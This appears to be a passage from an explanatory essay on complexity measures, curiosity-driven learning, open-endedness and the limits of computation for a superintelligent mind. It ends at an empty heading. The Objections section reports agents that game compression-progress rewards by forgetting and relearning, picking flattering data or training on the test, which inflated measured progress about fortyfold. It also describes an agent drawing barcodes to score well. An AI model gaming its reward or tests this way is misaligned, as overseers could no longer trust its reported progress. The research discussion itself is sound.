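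Under the strict definition, anything that a short program is likely to produce from random coin tosses has low sophistication. This is because the outputs about as probable as the actual one form a set that a short rule can describe, and the actual output is almost always an ordinary member of that set. If the universe consists of short laws plus random events, the same is presumably true of nearly everything in it, including libraries.

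This seems to come more from the measure than from libraries. Sophistication ignores how long a calculation takes, but no student could work out English grammar from the laws of physics. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a version with a time limit would avoid the problem, but they knew of no efficient way to estimate it.

Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced, is roughly the running time of the shortest program that outputs an object, or of the fastest program that is nearly as short. Strings of zeroes and random strings are both shallow, because their shortest programs finish almost as fast as they can print. A table of the best move in every possible chess position would probably be deep, because a short program could produce it from the rules of chess only after an immense search. Copying the table a billion times would add printing time but no more searching.

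Depth is also very hard to estimate, and it can be low for intricate things that take little time to make. For example, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, can quickly produce elaborate patterns from simple rules. Sophistication and depth are more closely related than they look. Aaronson and colleagues cite a theorem by Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow showing that refined versions of the two measures agree to within a small margin.

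Neither measure shows whether a particular observer can learn the structure. Theories of curiosity based on compression progress are attempts to answer that question.

### The coffee automaton

Carroll asked at a conference why the complexity of physical systems seems to rise and then fall, while entropy, or disorder, only rises. Aaronson sketched a possible answer using Kolmogorov complexity in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*. Their joint paper with Ouellette tests the idea on a simulated cup of coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream sits on top of the coffee, and again once the two have mixed completely. In between, there may be swirls and tendrils that take much longer to describe.

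The model is an n × n grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the more realistic version, each cell holds one particle, and at each step the computer swaps two neighbouring particles of different kinds. In a simpler version, the cream particles wander independently, and any number of them can share a cell.

Aaronson and colleagues measured complexity by blurring the picture and compressing it. They replaced each cell with the average of a square block around it, sorted the averages into three shades (mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed), and called the size of the resulting gzip file the apparent complexity. Blurring removes random specks, so a thorough mixture becomes an even brown. They estimated entropy by compressing the unblurred picture.

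Entropy kept rising in both versions, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. The maximum entropy grew in proportion to the number of cells, n², but the peak complexity grew only in proportion to n, so a cup with four times as many cells had about twice the peak complexity. The time to reach the peak grew in proportion to n².

Some of this complexity came from the method of measurement. Where the colour changes gradually from light to dark, some row of cells will lie on the border between two shades. Tiny random differences put some of its cells in one shade and some in the other, so the row becomes speckled. To reduce the effect, Aaronson and colleagues used seven shades and recoloured any cell that was within one shade of the majority in its row. The complexity curve then flattened in the independent version, but a peak remained in the swapping version.

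They also proved that the independent version never becomes complex. The expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time, and the average over a large enough block almost always stays close to the expected value. A program can therefore calculate the blurred picture, apart from small rounding errors, from the grid size n and the number of steps t alone. The information in it is at most about

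log₂ n + log₂ t + a constant

Enlarging the grid from 100 to a million cells on a side multiplies the number of cells by 100 million but raises this limit by only 13 bits, or by 40 bits if t increases in proportion to the number of cells.

A few days after the paper appeared online, the mathematician Brent Werness found a serious error in the experimental part. In an update to a blog post with the same title, Aaronson explained that the swapping version does not become complex either, which follows from a 2009 result by Liggett. The remaining peak probably came from border specks that the adjustment had missed. The length of a speckled border equals the width of the cup, which would also explain why the peak seemed to grow in proportion to n.

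A later study, *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions* (Ruijgrok, 2026), found a rise and fall in a one-dimensional version of the cup. Ruijgrok divided a column of 800 segments into 20 groups, averaged the results of 20 runs, sorted the colours into 12 shades, and counted the blocks of uniform shade from top to bottom. The count rose from 2 to 12 as the cream spread, then ended at 1. This result is compatible with the correction because the count measures a smooth change from light to dark rather than swirls. With only 12 shades, the count for such a gradient can't exceed 12, however large the cup is.

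In his 2025 podcast, Carroll described a new model that does become complex. It slides blocks of cells of random size in random directions, either sideways or up and down, so that many particles move together. The revised paper had not yet appeared, and he did not give figures for how the peak depends on grid size. He suspects that complexity needs forces or movements that coordinate matter over long distances. Gravity does this in the real universe, and the balance between gravity and pressure makes stars and planets possible.

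On this view, the amount of structure in a universe depends on its forces and age as well as its size. The early universe was nearly uniform, and in about 10^100 years, after the last black holes have evaporated, it will be close to empty. Carroll cannot quantify the universe's complexity today or say whether it has peaked, but he notes that star formation peaked about four billion years after the Big Bang and that most of the stars that will ever exist have already formed.

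### Why short laws can still surprise

A superintelligence might know all the laws of nature and still not know what they lead to. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can predict its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process takes. A planet's motion in a simple orbit is reducible, because a formula gives its position in a million years as easily as its position tomorrow. To find the millionth state of an irreducible process, even the most capable mind would have to work through about a million steps, though a faster computer would finish them sooner.

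Wolfram's best-known examples are rows of black and white squares that change according to a fixed rule. Carroll describes how a row with a single black square can develop into a pattern that looks chaotic. Even a very short program can be hard to predict. One of Aaronson's examples is a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. When he gave the example in 2014, nobody could prove whether such a program would ever stop.

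Turing proved that no procedure can predict for every program whether it will eventually stop. The Game of Life can simulate any computer, so no procedure can predict the fate of every starting pattern in it either. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some problems can be solved within a given number of steps but not within a much smaller number. *Complexity and Intelligence* applies such limits to a very capable mind: if a 400-bit program could unfold into a civilisation spanning many galaxies, that civilisation could still be unable to predict some other 400-bit programs.

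These theorems show that hard cases exist, but not which natural processes are among them. Wolfram's broader claim, that irreducibility is common in nature, is a conjecture. Nobody has proved that the weather or the evolution of life is irreducible, and a process that seems to have no shortcut may have one that nobody has found.

Even an irreducible process can have predictable features. In the coffee cup with independent particles, each particle's exact position depends on every random step it has taken, but a short calculation gives the blurred picture at any time. Much of science works this way. An engineer, for example, can calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. A superintelligence could probably find many more such shortcuts than people have found.

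According to *Complexity and Intelligence*, looking at the stars can tell observers where in the universe they are, but it is unlikely to teach them any mathematics that they could not learn from an equally large simulation. A mind inside the universe could not run a full simulation of that size, because its computer would be only part of the universe, so it might need fewer resources to learn by going to look. If the evolution of life is irreducible, visiting an inhabited planet could reveal the result of billions of years of natural computation that the mind could not feasibly repeat. A barren planet's history of collisions may be equally long and irreducible, but much of the result is the arrangement of its boulders.

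## Formal theories of curiosity and boredom

A formal theory of curiosity, unlike sophistication and logical depth, has to take the learner into account, because a curious machine needs a way to rank what it could look at next.

### Interest as bits saved

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a machine that stores everything it observes and keeps trying to rewrite the record in fewer bits. Whenever its compressor improves, a second component, the controller, receives a reward. The controller chooses the machine's actions, so it learns to seek out data on which the compressor can still improve. If L(p, h) is the number of bits that a compressor p needs to store a history h, the reward is

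interest = L(old compressor, h) − L(new compressor, h)

Both compressors have to work on the same history. Otherwise the machine could appear to improve merely by moving on to easier data.

Better prediction is a form of compression, because if you can predict data well, you only have to record the errors. Newton's law of gravity shortened the record of falling apples and other objects, and Einstein's theory shortened it further by explaining many of the remaining deviations. In Schmidhuber's terms, data is beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly and interesting while that description is getting shorter, so a favourite song can stay beautiful long after it stops being interesting.

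Suppose a learner must store three streams of a million bits each. The table shows roughly how many bits it needs as it learns.

| Stage | All zeroes | Fair coin tosses | Nested patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| After one discovery | under 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| After two | under 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| After three | under 1,000 | 1,000,000 | a few thousand |

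The zeroes are very interesting at the moment when the learner realises that they are all the same, but after that it has no more bits to save. The coin tosses never become interesting, because no rule shortens them. A biased coin would be interesting briefly, while the learner worked out the odds. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, the learner could then store a million tosses in about 469,000 bits, but it could expect to do no better.

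In the third stream, every bit appears twice in a row, so the learner can drop half of them. In what remains, each block of ten bits is followed by the same block in reverse, so it can drop half again. The 250,000 bits left over are the binary digits of π. Schmidhuber uses π as an example of data that looks random to a simple statistical learner, although a short program can calculate all of it. A learner that can search for programs may find this rule and compress nearly all the remaining bits. One that can only count frequencies will treat them as noise. Both end up finding the stream boring, even though the second learner has missed the last rule.

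### Why a fixed source runs dry

The savings from successive discoveries add up to the difference between the first description and the last, since everything in between cancels:

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L₍T−1₎ − L_T) = L₀ − L_T

The total can't exceed L₀ minus the shortest description the learner could ever reach. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) prove a similar result for an agent whose reward is the fall in its average prediction error on a fixed test. The agent's total reward is finite however long it runs.

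A larger universe supplies more data and so can raise the limit, but Schmidhuber's formula oddly gives a larger reward for the same discovery if more data has already been collected. Suppose that a rule about craters saves 100 bits per planet. A geologist who discovers it after 300 planets saves 30,000 bits, while one who discovers the same rule after a billion planets saves 100 billion. She would therefore get a larger reward by collecting more maps before looking for the rule. Mittal and Gupta's average avoids this problem because the rule lowers her error per planet by the same amount in both cases, so extra planets of the same kind add nothing to the total reward she could get.

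The limit applies to a source that does not change. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity*, has the more ambitious goal of an agent that never stops generating surprising data. He calls the model's learning progress the agent's "fun". The controller's job is to invent things that the model does not yet know but can easily learn, so such an agent would depend less on what it finds than on what it can make.

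### Boredom as a device

A curious agent also needs a reason to leave. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, supply one by making information lose value once the agent has absorbed it. Their agent has two models of its world. One predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the agent's action a. The other has to predict the next state without knowing which action the agent has chosen. The difference between their predictions is

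gap = D_KL[P(s′ | a, s) ‖ Q(s′ | s)]

where P and Q are the probabilities that the two models assign, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. Training the second model narrows the gap, and Yu and colleagues identify this narrowing with boredom. The agent's reward is the amount by which the gap has just narrowed:

reward = gap before training − gap after training

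They compare the two models to a child throwing a ball for a dog. The dog enjoys throws that it is still learning to anticipate, so once it can anticipate them all, the child has to invent a new one to keep the game going. Similarly, once the agent's usual actions have become predictable, repeating them earns it almost no reward, and it has to try others. In effect, it has both the alarm and the push that make up boredom on Elpidorou's account.

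Without this device, an agent that seeks unpredictable outcomes cannot register that it has already absorbed them, so it treats them as permanently novel and becomes fixated on a few. Yu and colleagues show that rewarding the agent for the size of the gap, rather than for narrowing it, also fails. The agent then tries fewer and fewer actions until it repeats only one. In their simulated landscape, agents with the complete device built more accurate models than the other curious agents they tested.

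Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example of the same kind of trap. An agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world could throw a fair die forever. Each throw provides about 2.6 bits by revealing which of six faces came up, but the agent gets no better at predicting the next throw.

Boredom can also come too early. Schmidhuber's agent loses interest in data it has failed to compress and expects to keep failing to compress. A learner that had found the first two patterns in the nested stream might search the rest for a long time without progress and leave just before it would have recognised π. A superintelligence that had grown bored with the universe might therefore have exhausted it or given up too soon.

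### When a source never runs dry

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines what it would take for a source to keep teaching an observer indefinitely. Suppose a system produces a series of artefacts, as a laboratory publishes papers, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be her error in predicting artefact T after seeing only the first t. The system is open-ended for her if it meets two conditions.

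**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

**Learnability:** for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

E stands for the average over any randomness in the artefacts. Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning today, any future artefact would eventually be followed by one she would predict even less well. Learnability means that each artefact becomes easier to predict as she sees more of those that came before it. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers would help her with the later ones.

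An endless string of zeroes fails the novelty condition because it soon stops surprising anyone. Coin tosses also fail it because, once the observer knows the odds, every future toss is equally hard to predict. A machine that switched every hour to a new, unrelated random pattern would keep surprising the observer, but it would not be learnable, because the old patterns would not help her predict the next one.

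The novelty condition also rules out a random survey of space. Suppose a traveller visits planets in random order and has seen 300 of them. From those 300, the 301st planet and the billionth are equally hard for her to predict, since any unvisited planet is equally likely to come up in either place. Her expected error can't keep rising, so the survey is not open-ended, however many planets there are. This is true even if every planet is inhabited. The condition therefore seems too strict, because ten thousand foreign civilisations could teach her a great deal before she ran out of them.

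Hughes and colleagues suggest that a reader could find Wikipedia open-ended for a while if somebody arranged the articles from easier to harder. The articles would eventually run out, and the paper allows for this by calling some systems open-ended only up to a time horizon. The reader's memory sets another limit. If she has forgotten what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule becomes harder to follow, and further reading stops helping. Hughes and colleagues expect that a superintelligence with a better memory might find a system open-ended for longer than people would.

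### Counting only useful information

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can be novel and learnable without helping an agent do anything better. For example, an agent might keep producing new, learnable strategies but never improve its results. Their definition therefore counts only the information an agent needs to earn a higher reward.

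They work with bandit problems, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. An agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, but doesn't know beforehand which actions pay best. If θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the agent's choice, the bit-equivalent of an average reward ρ is

B_ρ = the smallest possible I(θ; A) for which the average reward is at least ρ

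The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how much the choice A depends on the facts θ, so B_ρ is the least an agent has to know about its environment to earn ρ. Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its rewards, averaged over all rounds so far, grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

Most familiar bandit problems fail this test. With eight slot machines, an agent never needs more than three bits, which are enough to identify the best machine. This holds even if each machine pays a fixed amount with infinitely many decimal places. A single play would then reveal infinite information, but nearly all of it would be useless, like the exact positions of the boulders.

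Having infinitely many machines does not help if their payouts are independent draws from one distribution. After T rounds the agent has tried at most T machines, and identifying the best of them takes at most log₂ T bits. After 10²² rounds, roughly one for every star in the reachable universe, the limit is about 73 bits. Useful information in this environment grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, much like the number of record-breaking stars in a survey.

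Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that does pass, which they call the insatiable linear bandit. It works like an endless row of switches. Each switch, when on, changes the reward by a fixed but unknown amount. These amounts follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the switches are worth turning on. The agent may turn on any finite number at once, and it receives the total of their effects plus noise. An agent that knew which of the first m switches were good would earn about 0.08m on average, and there would always be more switches to test.

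An agent that only considered the first hundred switches could never use more than 100 bits. A standard algorithm that considers the entire row at once does even worse, because it turns on so many untested switches that its losses grow without limit. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can succeed by gradually widening the set of switches it considers. They also show that the rewards don't have to be unlimited, since a version in which every reward is either 0 or 1 is still open-ended.

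Both infinite environments contain endless independent unknowns. With the slot machines, the agent can use only one discovery at a time, so a better machine replaces the previous best, whereas the effects of the switches add up. A mind that searched space for the single best planet would be like the slot-machine player. If it could take something useful from each planet and combine it with what it already had, a larger universe could keep rewarding it for much longer. Nobody knows how closely any real exploration resembles a row of switches, and Zhu and Van Roy's definition so far covers only bandits, where an agent's actions never change the environment.

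### What a better learner finds interesting

In all of these theories, how much there is to learn from a source depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds every design new but can't understand any of them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them new and can learn from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of the subject understands them at once and may find nothing new. Schmidhuber suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop songs because most listeners can't hear its structure, and that people who have studied its principles tend to like it more.

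The total interest that an observer can get from a fixed source is

shortest description at the start − shortest description the observer can ever find

A superintelligence would lower both numbers. It would already know so much geology when it reached a barren planet that the first number would be small, and it would quickly learn any patterns that remained. But it could also find patterns that people miss. Where a geologist may have to record each boulder's position separately, a superintelligence might trace hundreds of boulders back to one impact and describe that impact instead. Whether it would get more from the planet than the geologist did depends on how much hidden order there is, and for boulders that may not be much.

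The game of Go shows both effects. The program AlphaGo learned to beat the best human players. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for experts, who can improve by studying its moves but still meet new strategies that defeat them. An average player eventually cannot follow what such a program is doing. Someone who already knew perfect play would never find its strategies novel.

Schmidhuber also describes a version of his measure that takes speed into account:

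cost of a program = its length in bits + log₂(its running time)

On this measure, making a program twice as fast counts as much as making it one bit shorter. A mind that knew all the laws of physics, and so already had a very short program for the universe, could still make progress by finding faster methods of calculation. But a method a billion times faster would count as a saving of only 30 bits.

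A learner may be able to change its own limits. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, argues that a person living a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology, because an agent's curiosity is limited by what it can sense, understand and do. Such an agent would therefore have a reason to spend resources on better senses, more memory or more computing power whenever the faster learning would be worth more than the resources spent. Csaky presents this as a hypothesis to test. If it is right, a superintelligence that had learned all it could from its surroundings might build new instruments before considering leaving.

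### Objections

Measuring compression progress can take a lot of computation, since a compressor has to go back over its entire history to check whether it has improved. Schmidhuber lists finding an accurate measure that takes little computation among the problems still to solve.

Approximate measures are easy to game. Mittal and Gupta point out that an agent that gains credit for learning but loses none for forgetting can earn credit forever by forgetting and relearning the same thing. If the agent's score depends on data it chose, it can pick data that raises its score. In their experiments with grid puzzles, this overstated real progress by a factor of about 40. An agent that trained directly on a small test appeared to improve while its performance on new examples got worse.

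Their remedy is to subtract losses as well as add gains, and to use a test that the agent can neither choose nor inspect. The agent's apparent progress can then exceed its real progress by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the test's largest error in scoring any model the agent might become. But someone has to write the test in advance, so it can't include questions about things that nobody has encountered yet. A fixed test also limits the total reward, however much the agent discovers. Adding questions along the way would remove that limit but create new opportunities to cheat.

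Hughes and colleagues argue that even if interest depends on the observer, whether a universe is interesting has a definite answer once one specifies the observer. They say researchers can test this by measuring how well the observer predicts what comes next. They also suggest that all sufficiently good predictors might eventually agree about what is interesting. By this they mean predictors that approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computable explanation and favours the shorter ones. No real machine can carry out that method in full, so two superintelligences might still disagree for a very long time.

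A more basic complaint is that these formulas ignore what makes a thing worth learning. A bit saved in describing the shapes of craters counts as much as a bit saved in describing the origin of life. Belikov considers an agent that draws pictures and gets a reward when one part of a picture helps predict another. It might draw barcodes or repeated textures, which would score well but bore most people. Adding a reward for variety would help, but the agent could still find a limited set of high-scoring pictures and cycle through them forever.

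Defenders usually reply by specifying separately what matters. Hughes and colleagues specify it in the observer's measure of error. For example, a research student reading a paper attends to the method and not the font, so only mistakes about the method count. Zhu and Van Roy specify it in the reward. Schmidhuber keeps curiosity separate from an agent's other rewards and defends it as a generally useful habit, assuming that a better explanation of the past helps with whatever the agent wants to do later.

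These replies work well enough for determining whether a particular observer can keep learning from a source, but they don't settle what the observer should care about. A botanist and a property developer could walk through the same meadow and each learn quickly about what matters to them, but neither could use the formulas to show that the other was studying the wrong thing.

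## Whether hard problems could run out for a finite mind

A mind that had learned all it could from its surroundings might turn to mathematics, where it would need no new data. There are infinitely many mathematical truths, but a curious mind needs problems that it can solve and that still teach it something, and its energy, memory and time are limited.

### What a Rubik's Cube can teach

A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, far more than anyone could work through, but people learn only a few lessons from solving it. In his essay *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that a beginner learns from a first cube that some sequences of moves swap a few pieces and leave nearly everything else in place, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach because no sequence of turns can swap just two pieces. As a child, he tried on and off for months to solve a cube before learning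 that somebody had taken it apart and reassembled it incorrectly. A cube reassembled at random has only a one in twelve chance of being solvable. A second cube may still be difficult, but solving it provides mostly practice rather than new ideas.

Yudkowsky builds a general argument about fun space from this example:

1. Learning uses up problems, because an insight makes later problems easier and nobody can have it for the first time twice.
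2. Smarter minds use problems up faster, because they generalise better.
3. Learning and greater intelligence also bring new problems within reach.
4. The new problems come within reach faster than the old ones wear out.

Yudkowsky argues for the first three steps, using the Rubik's Cube to illustrate the first. For the next two, he compares people with chimpanzees, which can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person but probably can't grasp parity. He also argues that someone who has solved a cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the mathematics of such moves. The fourth step is mostly an assumption. In 2002 he inferred from the change from apes to humans that fun space grows exponentially with intelligence, but he said he lacked the mathematics to show it. His comparison covers only two species, and he belongs to one of them, so it is weak evidence for a general law.

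A mind with N bits of memory can represent something like 2^N problems, but most of these are trivial, impossible or repetitive. *Complex Novelty* suggests that the number worth solving could grow much more slowly and still be enough to keep a mind occupied. Suppose the number is N². A human brain has very roughly 10^14 connections. If each counts as one bit, N² is 10^28, and a person who solved one problem a second would need about 3 × 10^20 years to finish. If the number were log₂ N instead, the same person would have only about 47 problems. Yudkowsky gives no reason to prefer one formula over the other.

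The speed of the mind matters too. A mind with a hundred times as many problems that solved them a thousand times as fast would finish in a tenth of the time. Establishing the fourth step requires comparing how quickly problems become available with how quickly the mind solves them, and nobody has measured either rate.

Yudkowsky expects a growing mind to leave each level of intelligence after exploring only a tiny fraction of what that level offers, so it would stay busy for as long as it could grow. A reader of his essay objected that if minds could copy insights directly from one another, each discovery would be new only once for the whole civilisation, and a billion minds would share one supply of problems.

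### An attempt to map minds to fun space

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, try to state the question more exactly. They represent every possible mind x and every possible piece of information y by a string of digits, and define a function that is either true or false:

fun(x, y) = access AND (novelty OR process)

Access means that the mind can turn the information into knowledge. Novelty means that it has never done so before, and process means that it enjoys the work, whether or not the result is new. Euclid could have enjoyed both novelty and process when he proved that there are infinitely many primes. Euler, who later found a different proof, already knew the result but could still enjoy the process. A biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual method gets novelty without much challenge, while washing the dishes usually offers neither.

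The function is like an endless table with a row for each mind and a column for each piece of information. A mind has infinite fun space if its row has infinitely many entries marked "true". Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they cannot prove that even the whole table has infinitely many true entries. They still expect enhanced minds to have plenty to do, because a mind that found every challenge easy could keep collecting new information by routine methods.

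That reassurance depends on a broad definition of novelty. Ziesche and Yampolskiy acknowledge that many new things bore people, but their formula counts any new information that a mind can understand. That includes the fact that 845 × 109 = 92,105, Yudkowsky's example of what might be left to discover after the deep insights had run out. If a mind of fixed size can take in only strings that fit in its memory, its row must also have finitely many true entries, because there are finitely many such strings. The mind could enjoy some of them again after forgetting them, as people do with films, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect more sophisticated minds to forget very little.

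### What logic guarantees

Mathematical logic guarantees an endless supply of some kinds of truth. By Gödel's theorem, on which Dyson relied, any consistent list of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and that a computer could write out leaves some question open. A mind could add an answer as a new axiom, but the longer list would leave another question open, and so on forever.

These gaps are not necessarily interesting. Gödel's proof shows how to construct, for any such list, a coded statement that means "this statement cannot be proved from the list." A mind that understood the method could write down the next example without learning much, just as the geologist could describe the next planet.

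In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a related limit that involves algorithmic information. For any such list of true axioms, there is a number L such that the axioms can never prove, of any particular string, that its shortest program is longer than L bits. The proof is short:

1. Write a program that checks every possible proof in order. When it finds a proof that some string needs more than L bits, it prints that string and stops.
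2. The program has to contain the axioms, the instructions for searching and the number L. Its length is about a + log₂ L bits, where a covers everything except L.
3. If L is large enough, the program is shorter than L bits. It would then print a string that supposedly needs more than L bits, which is a contradiction. So it never finds such a proof.

If a is 10,000 bits, an L of about 10,014 is large enough. Only finitely many strings have programs of 10,014 bits or fewer, so infinitely many strings need longer programs, but the axioms cannot prove this for any particular one of them. A mind that accepted each of these facts as a new axiom would never run out of new ones. But each fact only rules out a short description of one string, so the mind would learn little from a list of them.

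The Busy Beaver function comes closer to what Yudkowsky wants. A Turing machine is a very simple computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following rules that depend on which of a few internal states it is in. Some machines stop and others run forever. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with n states can run on a blank tape before stopping. The answer, BB(n), is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that does stop. For machines that use two symbols, the known values are:

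| States | Longest run before stopping, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | more than 2↑↑↑5 |

Researchers had known since about 1990 of a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting, but they could not rule out that another ran longer and still halted. The bbchallenge Collaboration, an online group of mostly amateur researchers, finished the proof in 2024 and described it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and they checked the whole proof by computer.

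For six states, the best lower bound when Yudkowsky wrote was about 2.5 × 10^2879. In 2025 a contributor known as mxdys raised it to 2↑↑↑5. This number is a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), in which the number of twos equals the value of a smaller tower containing 65,536 twos.

No algorithm can calculate BB(n) for every n. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether any machine ever stops, because a machine of size n that is still running after BB(n) steps will run forever. Turing proved that no general procedure can decide this. Any fixed set of methods for recognising machines that never stop must therefore fail on some machine, so a mind that wanted to settle every case would need new methods forever. This is a stronger guarantee than Gödel's recipe provides, because no single rule can produce all the new methods.

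### From endless truths to endless deep ones

Yudkowsky calls an insight deep if it makes many other problems easier. *Complex Novelty* suggests that, because the busy beaver function BB(n) eventually outgrows any formula, each new record-holding machine may behave in a new and interesting way. A mind with infinite time could then keep finding deep insights. Yudkowsky describes such arguments as suggestive but inconclusive and says they rely on loose analogies.

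The proof for five states is some evidence of how often a new case needs a new idea. A few general methods, such as detecting that a machine has entered a loop, settled almost all of the 181 million machines, and only about a dozen needed individual proofs. There were far more cases than ideas, as with the positions of the Rubik's Cube.

Some small Turing machines lead to serious mathematics. One six-state machine, which the bbchallenge researchers call Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down. It stops if it ever produces more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. When the researchers found it in 2024, they expected it to run forever but couldn't prove it. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one, which mathematicians had failed to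 solve for decades.

But the guarantee would hold even if every new method were a trick that worked on only one machine. A reader of *Complex Novelty* doubted that solving one more arbitrary mathematical problem is any better than carving one more table leg, which is how a character in Egan's novel spends his time. Logic can't settle this objection, because theorems about what is provable don't measure depth. Nothing in logic shows that deep insights will run out, either. Yudkowsky points out that any list of the deep insights people already know will be finite, but that this is no evidence that the list is complete.

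Even if the deep insights never ended, a finite mind might be able to reach only a few. The record-holding six-state Turing machine runs for far more steps than anyone could follow, so a mind would need a shortcut to learn whether it halts.

### How long a finite mind could keep thinking

In the same 1979 paper in which he defended an inexhaustible universe, Dyson tried to show that a mind could think forever on a limited store of energy. He assumed that a mind could run at any temperature. A colder mind would think more slowly, but each thought would cost less. In his model, the rate of thinking is proportional to the temperature T, and the power it uses is proportional to T². Suppose the mind cools over time t in proportion to t^(−α). Then

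total thoughts ∝ ∫ t^(−α) dt, which is infinite if α is at most 1

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−2α) dt, which is finite if α is more than 1/2

Any α between these limits seems to work, but Dyson found a problem with waste heat. The fastest rate at which a cold body can radiate heat falls as T³, so below a certain temperature the mind would produce heat faster than it could lose it. He therefore proposed hibernation. The mind would be awake for a share of the time proportional to T, but it would radiate heat all the time. This adds another factor of T to both totals:

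total thoughts ∝ ∫ t^(−2α) dt, which is infinite if α is at most 1/2

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−3α) dt, which is finite if α is more than 1/3

A value such as 0.4 meets both conditions. The total number of thoughts then grows as t^0.2, so having ten times as many thoughts would take the mind 100,000 times as long. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could go on forever on less energy than the Sun gives off in a day.

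Dyson also worried about memory, because a fixed number of atoms can hold only a fixed amount of digital information. He thought immortality would hardly be worthwhile if people had to erase their past to make room for new experiences. He suggested storing information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars moved apart, our descendants could measure the angle more precisely, but the number of digits they could store would grow only as the logarithm of time.

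Dyson's scheme needs surroundings that keep getting colder, but he wrote before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. In *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued that the scheme fails in an accelerating universe. Such a universe has a horizon that gives off faint radiation, and if dark energy stays constant, the temperature of that radiation will never fall below about 2 × 10^−30 kelvin. Once the mind had cooled to that temperature, it could no longer reduce the energy each thought uses, so its remaining energy would be enough for only a finite number of thoughts.

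Krauss and Starkman also argued that the scheme fails even without acceleration. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy, and a finite quantum system has a lowest energy level, so it can't keep making ever smaller changes. Dyson replied that the quantum argument applies to digital minds but perhaps not to analogue ones, which would store information in continuous quantities. If dark energy is fading, as the DESI results suggest, the argument from acceleration might fail and this second argument would matter more.

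In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman estimated how much computation would be possible if dark energy stays constant. They calculated that an observer could collect at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Erasing a bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the observer could erase about 10^120 bits. A reversible computer could avoid this limit because it never erases anything, but with a fixed memory and no new input, it would eventually return to its starting state and repeat the same steps.

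The physicist Seth Lloyd had reached a similar number by a different method in *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002). Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this limit to everything within the cosmic horizon and found that the universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

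It might seem that a finite mind must eventually repeat itself, because its memory has a finite number of states. But a memory of 400 bits, or 50 bytes, has

2^400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^120

states. That is already more than the number of operations in either estimate, so even a mind this small would run out of energy before it could pass through all its states. For a mind as large as a human's, let alone a superintelligence, the number of available states is not the first limit.

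A mind could avoid repeating itself without learning anything. A 400-bit counter could count upwards for as long as the energy lasted without repeating a number, and it would learn nothing. A mind that kept having slightly different thoughts about the same few ideas would be in a similar position.

The difficulty of the remaining problems is likely to matter much sooner. A mind that looked for proofs by checking every string of symbols could perform 10^120 operations without covering all the 400-bit strings, each about as long as 50 characters of ordinary text. Finding longer proofs takes insight, and nobody can say in advance how much a given problem will require. A finite mind could therefore stop because the remaining problems required more computation than it had, even though there were infinitely many of them.

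### The mathematics of 2026

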